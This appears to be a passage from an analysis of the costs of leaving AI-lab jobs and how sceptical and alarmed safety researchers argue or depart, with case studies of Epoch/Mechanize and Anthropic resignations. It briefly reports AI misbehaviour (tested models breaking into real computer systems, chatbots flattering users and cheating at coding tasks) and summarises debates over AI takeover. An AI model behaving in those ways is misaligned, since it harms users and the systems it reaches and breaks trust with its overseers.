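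For people who already work at an AI company, the cost of leaving depends on how many of their shares have vested, or become theirs to keep. Technology companies commonly spread vesting over four years, and an employee who leaves early gives up the unvested shares. An Anthropic employee with 10,000 unvested options at an exercise price of $2.91 would forfeit about $801,000 at the $83 share price, and one with 100,000 would forfeit about $8 million.

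Leaving costs the most for people who joined before the share price rose sharply and still have much of their grant left to vest. The earliest employees may have vested most of theirs. The newest will also lose unvested shares, but another company can fairly easily replace shares granted at today's price. It would find it much harder to match options that have gained 28 times their purchase price.

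Limits on when staff may sell shares delay the money but don't normally take vested shares away from someone who leaves. Fore reports that Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and that another 35% becomes available after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, says many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. A private company has more power over people who leave, because it can decide whether former employees may take part in share sales it arranges.

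Once the money is available, researchers may find it much easier to leave. Someone who has $10 million and earns 3% a year on it after inflation gets $300,000 a year without working, which is more than the bottom of METR's range. They can afford to take a university job, and have little to fear from being sacked for an unpopular opinion. They can also afford to stop working and never think about AI risk again. Palazzolo raised the possibility of mass departures on the day of the listing, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, but it is too early to count them.

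Anthropic has apparently tried to hire people who would stay for reasons other than its stock. Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that the company asks candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero. Honest answers would help it pick people who are attached to the work, like the engineer in the example who stayed and argued, but a candidate who wants the stock can guess the right answer.

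Anthropic's employees also have a vote, which they would presumably lose by leaving. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, creates Class E shares for employees other than the co-founders. These shares have no economic value and carry votes only on certain limited matters. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with the power to elect most of the board. Losing the vote is a small loss for one person, but few employers give their staff such a formal way to be heard.

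### Contracts and visas

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. That is a much heavier penalty than losing unvested shares, since an employee might have most of their savings in the company. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It removed the promise from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

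A ban on criticism probably restricts dissenters with higher estimates of the danger more than those with lower ones. A researcher who thinks the company is reckless can hardly explain why without criticising it, while one who thinks the danger is exaggerated may have nothing bad to say about the company. Confidentiality terms are a bigger obstacle for the sceptic. If the best evidence that models are safer than people fear comes from unpublished tests, a former employee can't use it.

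Non-compete clauses stop people from working for a rival for a period after they leave. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them for some staff in Britain, for up to a year, while continuing to pay them. These people lost little money, but a year is a long time to be away from research that changes quickly. They had time to write, but they still had reason not to displease the company that was paying them. California generally refuses to enforce non-competes, so the same company may be much easier to leave in San Francisco than in London. Judging how hard it would be for a particular person to leave requires reading the contract they signed, since companies can change their terms from one year to the next.

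Notice periods matter less. Many employees in the United States give two weeks' notice out of courtesy. British contracts often require one to three months, but the employee is paid throughout.

For foreign researchers in the United States, the visa can matter more than any of this. Companies usually have to enter new foreign recruits in an annual lottery for H-1B visas, the main work visa for specialists. METR is exempt as a nonprofit research organisation, and tells applicants it can probably sponsor them outside the lottery. A researcher who got a visa this way would normally have to enter the lottery to join an AI company, and might lose. Anthropic promises in its job advertisement to make every reasonable effort to get recruits a visa, but says it can't succeed for every role and every candidate.

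A visa can therefore tie a sceptic to a nonprofit that a citizen would be free to leave. It also makes dismissal more frightening, because someone who loses the job may soon have to leave the country. In the decision model, this pushes people towards silence. The British government's AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but some of its posts require security vetting, which usually depends on having lived in Britain for two years or more.

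### Four moves with very different prices

| Move | Salary | Equity | Other losses | Likely price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit or government institute to AI company | Similar or higher in California, much higher in London | New shares | Friends, purpose, perhaps a visa | Often negative |
| Safety team to capabilities team in the same company | About the same | Vesting continues | Teammates, purpose | Close to zero |
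| AI company to AI company | Similar | Unvested shares, unless the new employer replaces them | Up to a year under some non-competes | From negative to several million dollars |
| AI company to nonprofit or university | Somewhat lower at METR, much lower at a university | Unvested shares, with none to replace them | Computing, early access to models | High for some, low for people who are already rich |

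Transfers within a company deserve the most attention from anyone worried about silent exit. The employee keeps the same employer, visa and work friends, and their shares continue to vest. Most of their skills also remain useful. Anthropic asks its safety researchers for significant experience in software or machine-learning engineering but only "some familiarity" with technical safety research, so a good candidate for the safety team could often do capabilities work instead.

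A researcher who transfers from safety to another team at the same company gives up almost nothing, so even a modest drop in their risk estimate could make the move attractive. A safety researcher who now thinks the danger is 2% instead of 20% may find it more interesting to make the next model better at mathematics. Outsiders can't count these moves, because the researcher needn't resign and can keep a job title such as "member of technical staff". A research director could count them by comparing team lists a year apart, and could ask the people who moved why they did.

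An internal transfer may also harm dissent less than a move to another company. The researcher can still have lunch with the safety team and read its internal papers, so they can keep arguing if both sides want to. But the team doesn't have to answer a sceptic who no longer attends its meetings.

If a researcher keeps doing safety work, moving from one company to another is likely to have the least effect on opinion in the field. Researchers who leave a company for a nonprofit or university may even speak out more, because publishing is a larger part of the job. The cost of leaving falls mainly on people with valuable unvested shares. Some will wait for the next vesting date, and a researcher who intends to leave in six months has good reason to avoid a quarrel until then.

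### One move worked through

Suppose a US citizen who works as a researcher at METR earns $350,000, the middle of the lower advertised range. An AI company offers $425,000, the middle of Anthropic's range, plus new shares worth $300,000 a year. The values given to the shares and to friends, standing and purpose are assumptions. The figures are before tax.

| Item | Effect of moving, per year |
|---|---|
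| Salary | +$75,000 |
| New shares | +$300,000 |
| One month without pay between jobs, spread over four years | −$7,000 |
| Friends, standing and sense of purpose | −$100,000 |
| **Total** | **+$268,000** |

The price of exit is therefore minus $268,000 a year, and arguing would have to be worth more than that to compete with leaving.

Suppose the same researcher had the same offer two years earlier, but then thought catastrophe was likely and therefore valued the friends, standing and purpose at $400,000. Moving would have meant a loss of $32,000 a year, so the researcher would have stayed. Someone who counted only pay would see a gain of $375,000 on both dates and couldn't explain why the researcher hadn't left earlier, because only the researcher's risk estimate had changed.

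The result also depends heavily on the new shares. Without them, the researcher who values the other items at $100,000 would lose $32,000 a year by moving. New shares are the hardest item for an outsider to observe, so estimates of the cost of leaving will often be wrong by more than the difference in salary.

Standing is also hard to value because the social effect of a move can change over time. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. A nonprofit researcher who joins the company may now lose friends who would have approved of the same move a few years ago. But the calculation should include only friendships that end because of the move. A sceptic who has already argued with all their colleagues may have lost those friendships anyway, and so has less to lose by leaving than one who has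 kept quiet.

A sceptic may also feel more comfortable at the company. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) as ordinary engineering. He thinks this plays down the danger a good deal. The filing was written for investors, and the staff may well be more worried than it suggests. Still, someone who has spent two years disagreeing with colleagues at a nonprofit might be glad to work for an employer that describes the risk this way in public.

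### Whether AI is shrinking the market for researchers

These estimates of what leaving costs hold only if companies keep wanting human researchers. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI systems improve AI systems. Its safety team has a similar aim, and one topic in the alignment advertisement is building a system that speeds up and improves alignment research. If this works well enough, a machine-learning engineer's options elsewhere could become much worse, and this would happen at all the leading companies at about the same time.

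Job advertisements in 2026 showed little sign that beginners were having a harder time. METR's pay was well above its 2024 level, and the AI Security Institute was still recruiting at every level from junior to principal scientist in September. Fast AI Jobs counted 400 open roles at Anthropic at the end of June. But an employer can raise pay while hiring fewer people, and none of these figures shows how many qualified people applied for each job, so they don't rule out that beginners are struggling more.

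Beginners probably have the most to worry about. The AI Security Institute distinguishes research scientists, who choose the questions and design the experiments, from research engineers, who write the code that runs them. AI systems can now do much of the engineers' work, and many people used to start their careers by writing routine code. An experienced engineer who can direct many AI agents and notice when they go wrong may be worth more than before. METR's requirement of eight years' experience for its infrastructure job fits this pattern, but the job includes responsibility for security and access, so METR might have required that much experience anyway.

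If the market shrinks, the decision model implies that some engineers who would have left for a much better job will stay and argue, and some junior engineers with modest alternatives will stop speaking up. Employees with millions in vested shares are less exposed to a shrinking market, because automation that makes their labour cheaper could also raise the value of their shares.

How fast researchers expect AI to progress will affect when they leave. Someone who expects machines to do most research within two years has a reason to take a high salary now, while companies still pay it. Dissenters who give a lower estimate of the risk often, but not always, expect slow progress too. Those who do can expect the good offers to last, so they have less reason to hurry and can spend a year arguing before they go.

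## Tracing researchers with lower risk estimates: who left and who argued

To find out whether sceptics argue before they leave, we need to know when each researcher first disagreed in a form that others could answer, and when they left. These dates are fairly easy to find for a few well-known people, who have written thousands of words about their views on public forums. They are hard to find for most former staff of safety organisations, and for some, outsiders cannot find them at all.

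### Coding the cases

A research director or funder could trace the people at one organisation as follows.

1. List everyone who did relevant work there during a chosen period, including those who are still there. Archived staff pages and the author lists of papers supply most of the names. People who moved to another team in the same company belong on the list too.
2. Find what each person said about the risk before leaving, and copy out the event and the deadline they had in mind.
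3. Date the earliest statement in which the person disagreed with the prevailing view. The best-known statement may have come years later.
4. Date the exit, if possible from the day the person decided to go, and note whether they left the employer, safety work or the public debate.
5. Give the case one of the codes below.

| Code | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| Silent exit | A low estimate and a departure, with no disagreement that colleagues or the public could answer |
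| Argument then exit | Disagreement while the person could still hope to change something, then a departure |
| Exit then argument | A departure, then the first disagreement |
| Argument without exit | Disagreement from someone who stayed |

Many people will fit none of these, and the coder should mark them as unknown instead of guessing. The order of dates can also mislead when they are close together. Somebody who has already signed with a new employer may publish a sceptical essay in their last month at the old one. The coder would then record argument followed by exit, although the person had stopped trying to persuade the old employer.

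### Epoch AI and Mechanize

The best-documented case comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures and forecasts progress in AI. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded Epoch in 2022, announced the company Mechanize with two Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data from which AI systems can learn to do people's jobs. Its founders want to automate the whole economy. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Barnett had already left Epoch and that the other two would stay for about another month.

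The dates of Barnett's disagreement are the easiest to establish. In January 2024 he published *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* on LessWrong, a website where much of the field argues. That May, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out its plan to campaign for a halt to advanced AI development. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of very high risk estimates. Barnett replied to the plan that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80% unless the world paused, whereas he put it below 20%. He also complained that they made no new predictions about what would happen before the catastrophe, so nobody could check their theory in time.

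Barnett's risk estimate depends on what he counts as doom. In 2023 he described a future in which people gradually hand power to AI systems, whose values then drift until they stop listening to humans. He called this somewhat likely and very bad. Two years later a critic compared that comment with Mechanize's writings and suggested that he had conveniently changed his mind. Barnett answered that some of his views had changed, but that he still largely stood by the forecast. He said that he objected to AI systems seizing power by force, but that a transfer of power through law and trade would probably be good, or at least neutral. Two people who expect much the same future can therefore give different risk estimates if only one of them considers it a catastrophe.

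Erdil and Barnett explained their doubts at length on Epoch AI's podcast on 28 March 2025 (Grilo, 2025, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*). In reply to the common fear that AI systems will end up with values incompatible with human ones, Erdil said that human values already vary widely and mostly concern the person who holds them, since people care far more about their own health than about a stranger's. Barnett expected AI systems to live within a framework of laws, agreements and trade, as people do. He argued that a powerful country could easily wipe out a small island, but would lose more than it gained by breaking a treaty to do so. He called himself an optimist about AI, but accepted that it could push wages below subsistence.

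The episode came out less than three weeks before Mechanize launched. Founders seldom plan a company that quickly, so Erdil may have decided to leave before he recorded it. Going by the podcast alone, he argued his view before he left, but only just.

It is harder to tell whether Besiroglu argued for his views before Mechanize launched. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with him and Erdil, came out on 17 April 2025, around the time of the launch, so it can't show that he argued first. Besiroglu told Patel that frustration with bad arguments about the future of AI was a large part of why he started Epoch, and that it still motivated him. Patel, who has invested in Mechanize, writes in the episode description that both guests think the whole "alignment" framing is wrong and expect human-level AI in 2045 or later. Besiroglu had, however, appeared on an earlier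 Epoch podcast with Erdil and Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director. One listener took its message to be that academics had good models but didn't take AI seriously, while the safety community took AI seriously but lacked good models.

Some critics suspected that the founders held their opinions because of their business. The dates count against this in Barnett's case. He complained in May 2024, about eleven months before the launch, that MIRI's theory made no checkable predictions. That complaint became the central argument of an essay he wrote with his co-founders in November 2025.

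The case is a weaker test of the silencing prediction than it looks. Epoch let its researchers criticise the safety community on its own podcast, and its director shared some of their doubts. The researchers' risk estimates were low compared with the wider field's, but perhaps not compared with their colleagues'. Their chance of losing their jobs for speaking up (*d* in the decision model) must have been close to zero.

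### Traitors, donors and what Epoch was for

Dyos reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, replied to Besiroglu's announcement with "You are a traitor". *You Better Mechanize*, a critical round-up of the launch, calls the company a pivot from its founders' previous work. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with their money and careers, users argued at length about whether the three founders had betrayed anyone.

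Whether the anger at Epoch was understandable depended partly on whether Epoch had ever been a safety organisation. Those who found it understandable pointed out that much of Epoch's money came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and that Epoch had raised money and advertised jobs on the forum. Others replied that Epoch had promised forecasts and delivered them. Sevilla noted that people far more worried than he was relied heavily on Epoch's work.

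Barnett denied redirecting money meant for slowing AI. He wrote that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding and didn't plan to make meaningful use of the tests or data from his earlier jobs. He also rejected the idea that accepting a salary from a donor's grant obliged him to share the donor's opinions forever. One commenter replied that people can owe this kind of loyalty for a limited time, and would call a lawyer who trained at an environmental group and went straight to a timber company something of a traitor. The commenter probably wouldn't have said the same of Barnett, though. A firmer critic answered that the word "meaningful" gave him a lot of leeway, and worried that forecasting groups would now hesitate to hire people with low risk estimates.

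How to code the three departures depends on this dispute. They were moves from safety to capabilities work if Epoch did safety work, but not losses to the safety field if Epoch was a neutral forecaster. Epoch was at least close to AI safety, since it drew money and recruits from the same places and safety researchers used its results. All three stayed in the debate after leaving. Barnett later wrote that he still considered himself an effective altruist, and complained that slowing AI had become a "sacred" value for much of the movement.

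The reaction may also have given other sceptics a reason to keep quiet that is unrelated to their current employer. Barnett had argued publicly for more than a year, so his views were well known when he co-founded a capabilities company, and some people called him a sellout. A researcher who has never argued publicly can join a capabilities team without an announcement and will probably avoid such criticism.

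### What the founders argued after they left

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that AI systems made with current methods will develop strange preferences and, once powerful enough, kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that the book offers parables instead of the evidence its argument needs.

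The book's online appendix lists real misbehaviour, including chatbots that flattered users, cheated at programming tasks or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human failings, and rare ones, so they don't point to alien motives. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of a system's motives, because companies trained the systems to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by this reasoning, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, and that no test could disprove a theory that fits both good and bad behaviour.

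Barnett and colleagues also criticize the book's comparison of AI training to evolution, which shaped people to have children but left them with a taste for ice cream. Evolution works only on genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network, directly adjusts all of the network's internal numbers. They think gradient descent is more like learning in the brain, and upbringing often works as intended. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too.

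Finally, they deny that humanity will get only one try at making AI safe. They expect AI systems to pass through a stage of being, like Microsoft, too powerful for anyone to switch off at will but far too weak to conquer the world. During that stage, they argue, people can notice faults and fix them, as they did with cars and planes.

Critics replied to each of these points. A forum user called S.K. responded to the essay passage by passage and gave an example that looks less human, a version of ChatGPT that became obsessed with spirals. Another reader thought it didn't matter whether an AI's motives were alien, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish aims could also be a disaster. On evolution, one commenter argued that gradient descent may adjust every number in a network, but developers steer it with a fairly simple scoring rule that would easily fit into DNA. A reader more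 sympathetic to the essay answered that developers also choose the training data, which gives them far finer control than evolution had.

The disagreement about testing is the hardest to settle. S.K. argues that no current system could survive without people, so a plot against them would gain it nothing, and the absence of plots is weak evidence. This is a fair point, but in making it S.K. concedes much of Barnett and colleagues' complaint that the theory predicts little about present systems. The theory could still be true even if it can't be tested yet. The practical question is whether the faults people find and fix in moderately powerful systems will resemble those of much stronger ones, and neither side can answer it yet.

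The three founders kept arguing, but they had an unusual reason to, since they owned the company that critics were attacking. The essay opens with the charge that their work will destroy the world. An engineer who joins a large AI company has less need to answer critics and may need permission to do so.

They also had more trouble reaching their old audience. More than two months passed before someone else, Vasco Grilo, copied the essay to the Effective Altruism Forum on 27 January 2026. A user who recommended it on LessWrong hadn't seen anyone discuss it there. One reply suggested that the founders expected a hostile reception, and another that readers had lost interest because of the founders' earlier bad arguments. Both guesses fit the decision model's assumption that *q*, the chance of persuading former colleagues, falls after a departure.

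### The director who stayed

Sevilla also became more sceptical, but he didn't leave Epoch. In the April 2025 discussion, he wrote that he had helped start it to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and that he had grown more doubtful of the danger as he learned more. On balance, he favoured faster development. He wasn't very worried about a violent AI takeover, but he did worry about concentrated power and people gradually losing influence. He said he had stayed despite opportunities to join major AI labs because he thought his work at Epoch did more good.

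Like the hypothetical engineer who was attached to the work, Sevilla had good alternatives but stayed and argued. He was not a typical employee, though, because as a director he had only funders to fear, not a manager, and could shape the organisation to suit his opinions.

His explanation of why people didn't already know his views is more widely relevant. He wrote that he had tried to be open about them, but he had changed his mind often and telling everyone about each change took time. A busy person can fall behind in reporting what they think without anyone threatening them. One forum user who looked for earlier signs of his views found a January 2025 post in which he called slowing AI a mistake, but that is an opinion about policy, not an estimate of the risk.

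He gave his fullest account only when critics were asking what Epoch stood for. In that respect, the departures led someone who stayed to speak out more, as the flight from East Germany did on a vastly larger scale. He had said that faster progress might help his older relatives, and some critics called this selfish. He replied that he was frustrated at being expected to pretend he didn't put the people closest to him first.

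Sevilla also wrote that he wouldn't accept a 100-year delay even if it cut the chance of a bad outcome from 15% to 1%. These figures describe a hypothetical trade-off, so it would be a mistake to record 15% as his estimate.

### Technical researchers who argued for low risk

Several machine-learning researchers have publicly argued that the risk is low without leaving research. One is Nora Belrose, who led work at the nonprofit EleutherAI on how neural networks function internally. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a 2024 study based on interviews with 17 safety experts, Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and the chance that AI would lock in extreme inequality at about 5%. Belrose thought the inequality might be worse than death for the world. If it counts as a comparable catastrophe, Belrose's risk estimate is about 6% rather than 1%.

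Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student, published a long reply in March 2023 to an interview in which Yudkowsky predicted that everyone would die. Pope argued, among other things, that habits of mind from computer security, where people assume a clever enemy, are poorly suited to machine learning. Later that year he and Belrose wrote *AI is easy to control*. They stressed that developers can read and change everything inside an AI system, which nobody can do with a human brain.

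Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer that language models had turned out to be reasonable. A user can ask for a small program in a few words and usually get what they had in mind, unlike in the older stories about literal-minded genies. Turner thought a takeover was possible only if a person ordered one. He also joined Barnett's argument with MIRI in May 2024. He argued that if MIRI's researchers had become more confident, they must have seen something that their theory predicted better than its rivals did, so the theory must have been testable all along. After a sharp exchange, he said he wouldn't miss the site. He kept doing safety research, so at most he was leaving one venue for debate.

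Ben Goertzel, a former director of research at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), published an essay in October 2010 rejecting what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who built advanced AI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. Goertzel thought nobody had written down a rigorous argument for this. Judged by the essay alone, his case is coded as exit then argument. But he had long been trying to build such systems and had debated the subject with Yudkowsky for years, so a statement of his disagreement from before he left could easily change the code.

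| Person | View of the risk | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett | Below 20% for doom this century | Argument then exit |
| Erdil | Rejects the usual picture of misalignment, no figure | Argument then exit, narrowly |
| Besiroglu | Rejects the "alignment" framing, no figure | Uncertain |
| Sevilla | Increasingly sceptical, no figure | Argument without exit |
| Belrose | About 1% for takeover, 5% for locked-in inequality | Argument without exit |
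| Turner | Doubts that AI would take over unprompted | Argument without exit |
| Goertzel | Rejects the "Scary Idea" | Exit then argument, perhaps wrongly |

These people argued even though they could probably have found well-paid work outside safety. That rules out the strongest form of the silencing prediction, in which good outside options keep nearly everyone quiet. But the table is very weak evidence of how common silence is, because anyone who compiles such a table starts from people who spoke.

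### People who leave no essay

A coder can classify a case as a silent exit only if they know the person had a low risk estimate, and the usual evidence for that is something the person wrote. Anyone who wrote it before leaving wasn't silent, and anyone who wrote it afterwards is coded as exit then argument. A search of public statements will therefore find almost no silent exits, even if there have been hundreds.

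Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 people have left an organisation. Six of them argued for low risk before they went, nine are known to have shared their colleagues' views, and 25 left no record of their views. The share of sceptics who left silently could then be anywhere from zero, if none of the 25 had a low estimate, to 81% (25 of 31), if all of them did. Since more reading can't narrow that range, the coder would need to hold a few private conversations. If the coder reaches ten of the 25, chosen at random, and two admit to doubts they never voiced, the best guess is that five of 11 sceptics, or 45%, left silently. With so few interviews, this would still be a rough figure.

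Even people who stay often leave no written record of their views. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* began the project because many views about AI risk exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI labs and shared offices. Many of the 17 experts described a concrete disaster only when pressed, and many had little confidence in their own probabilities. Seven accepted the story of a takeover by a misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. The interviewer had expected less opposition to standard views. The sample was small, and the interviewer sought out varied opinions. It also included only people who took the risk at least somewhat seriously, so it would have missed anyone who had stopped taking it seriously and left.

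Outsiders can also make the opposite error and assume that a sceptic who argued only over lunch stayed silent. Former colleagues could correct this if someone asked them.

The field can lose sceptical arguments as well as sceptical people. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, gave selection effects as one reason to distrust estimates as high as 80% by 2070. Though Sempere still considered the risk important, he argued that people who already find the danger convincing do more to discover and spread arguments for it. If this is right, a sceptic who leaves early may never have developed a publishable case.

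Data on careers cover far more people but don't record their beliefs. MATS is a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. In 2025 Ryan Kidd, one of its directors, used LinkedIn and personal websites to look up the careers of the 292 people who had finished before that year, and found information on 242. About 80% of those 242 were still working on AI safety and about 10% were working on capabilities, only a handful of them at the leading AI companies.

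About 24 of the 242 alumni Kidd traced, or 10 per cent, had gone into capabilities work. If all 50 he couldn't trace had done the same, the share would rise to roughly a quarter. That is very unlikely, though people who have left a field may be harder to find. The figures suggest that most alumni don't move into capabilities work within a few years, but we can't tell from them how many of the 24 had come to think the danger was small, or how many had told anyone that.

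A job change is poor evidence of a change of belief. People move for better pay, to live near a partner or to get away from a bad manager. Some join capabilities teams because they think the danger is large and want careful people working on it. Suppose that 30% of an organisation's staff have low risk estimates, and that 15% of these sceptics move to capabilities work in a year, compared with 5% of their colleagues. For every 1,000 staff, 45 sceptics and 35 others would move, so 44% of those who moved would not be sceptics.

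The reverse problem arises with people who announce a change of mind but don't mention their work. One LessWrong user explained that deception by AI systems now seemed unlikely, that good behaviour was probably simple to teach, and that companies would profit from keeping AI under control. This counts as voice, but a coder who doesn't know where the user works cannot date an exit.

A training programme could fill much of this gap by asking everyone the same question about their risk estimate when they join and every year afterwards, wherever they work. The answers would have to be confidential, or the people with the most to lose from an unpopular opinion would give the number they thought was expected. The programme would then know whose estimate had fallen before they changed jobs, and could ask those people whether they had told anyone about it.

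## Comparing them with researchers who left because they thought the risk was higher

Researchers who quit because they think AI is more dangerous than their employer admits have much the same skills as the sceptics, and the same companies want to hire them. They are the closest thing to a control group for the prediction that people who can easily leave will keep quiet, because they face a similar job market but disagree with their employers in the opposite direction. Several have left with open letters, newspaper essays and television interviews, which suggests that being able to leave easily is not enough on its own to keep people quiet.

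### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and announced it that day in seven posts on X. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. Pretraining is capabilities work, although some reporters called him a safety researcher.

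He criticised the two companies for different things, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's had, but believed they must develop advanced AI first because no rival would act as responsibly. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who tone this down for the press express fear in private. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), quotes another post, in which he said the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

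Coxon's accusations against Anthropic were milder than the headlines suggested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared it would cut corners under pressure. He also thought people there were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China. He mostly revealed what his colleagues believed, which they could confirm or deny.

Two safety leads who stayed at Anthropic confirmed Coxon's claim within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, added that more senior employees are more concerned. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) explains that Coxon left because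 the company's reasoning seemed too weak to keep working under, while Hubinger stayed because he found it good enough.

These replies make Coxon an awkward example of someone who dissented because he thought the risk was higher. He thought executives understated the danger in public, but his own estimate may have been close to Hubinger's. He and Hubinger disagreed about whether someone with that estimate should keep building AI, so anyone who compared only their risk estimates might miss the dissent.

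It isn't clear how much Coxon argued for change before he resigned. He told ABC News, in *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), that the big risks came up in conversation around twice a week wherever one worked in the company, but that doesn't show that he pressed managers to change course. On the public evidence, he resigned first and made his argument afterwards, at most a few hours later. Even one earlier memo to his manager arguing for change would alter that conclusion.

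### What the resignation changed

*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By paddo's count, the first post had 169 million views by 13 September, compared with about 6 million for the resignation announcement of Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI until May 2024.

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) lists their proposals, including a compulsory "kill switch", a special committee and Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI. The Republican leaders of both chambers showed no sign of hurrying, and the House had only four sitting days left before the election. One senior Democrat said anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their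 credibility.

Four days after the posts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. He then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Coxon called the essay a substantial step, though Amodei ruled out halting the training of new models.

Coxon deserves only part of the credit for this. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused some work over the summer, after models being tested broke into real computer systems. Coxon may have influenced the timing of Amodei's remarks more than their content.

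In October Coxon was due to testify to New York City Council, which was considering a bill to pay whistleblowers a share of any fines that AI companies incur. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) names Alex Turner as another expected witness and calls him a former Google DeepMind researcher. In 2024 Turner doubted that an AI would try to take over unless a person ordered it to. He therefore argued his view while at Google DeepMind and left later, although his view of the risk may also have changed.

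### Five other departures

Leike voiced his disagreement inside OpenAI before he left. He wrote that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities "for quite some time", and that safety had given way to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month he left, and American Bazaar describes him as leading safety research there.

Steven Adler, a safety lead at OpenAI, left late in 2024 after four years but did not announce it publicly until 27 January 2025. In the announcement, quoted in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025), he called the race to build human-level AI "a very risky gamble" and said no company had solved alignment. Adler went on to write about AI safety independently.

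Mrinank Sharma led a research team at Anthropic that worked on safeguards against misuse and other harms. When he left in February 2026, he posted a letter saying that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He said little about what Anthropic had done wrong, beyond describing constant pressure to set aside what matters most. But *Why I Left Anthropic* also mentions two internal documents he had written, one about planning for high-risk worlds and one about making the company more transparent and accountable to its own staff. Confidentiality agreements stop him from publishing them. He had expected little interest from outsiders, and planned to spend some time in silence and perhaps study poetry.

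Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week, after two years there, with an essay in the New York Times. CNN reports that she had "deep reservations" about the company's plans for advertising. She feared that OpenAI could manipulate users with what they had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs. She had an academic fellowship at Harvard to fall back on. Hitzig warned about a serious harm other than human extinction, so she is a higher-estimate dissenter only if the term covers every kind of risk.

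Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to research models that operate computers, and rose to lead a team that built research infrastructure. He left around the end of August 2026 without public comment. Three months later, in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) explained that he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. He thought the company had sped up the race and made cooperation on safety harder by distrusting its rivals. He had some of these doubts while he worked there. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter, adds that he called the culture a kind of hive mind at the time.

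| Person | Before leaving | On leaving | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders | Critical posts | Safety research at Anthropic |
| Adler | Unclear | Silent for some weeks | Critical post, then independent writing |
| Sharma | Two internal documents | Open letter, vague about Anthropic | Planned silence, perhaps poetry |
| Hitzig | Unclear | Newspaper essay | Academic fellowship |
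| Zarkesh | Called the culture a hive mind | No public comment | Open letter after three months, no new employer announced |
| Coxon | Unclear | Seven posts and a newspaper interview | Said he was leaving the industry |

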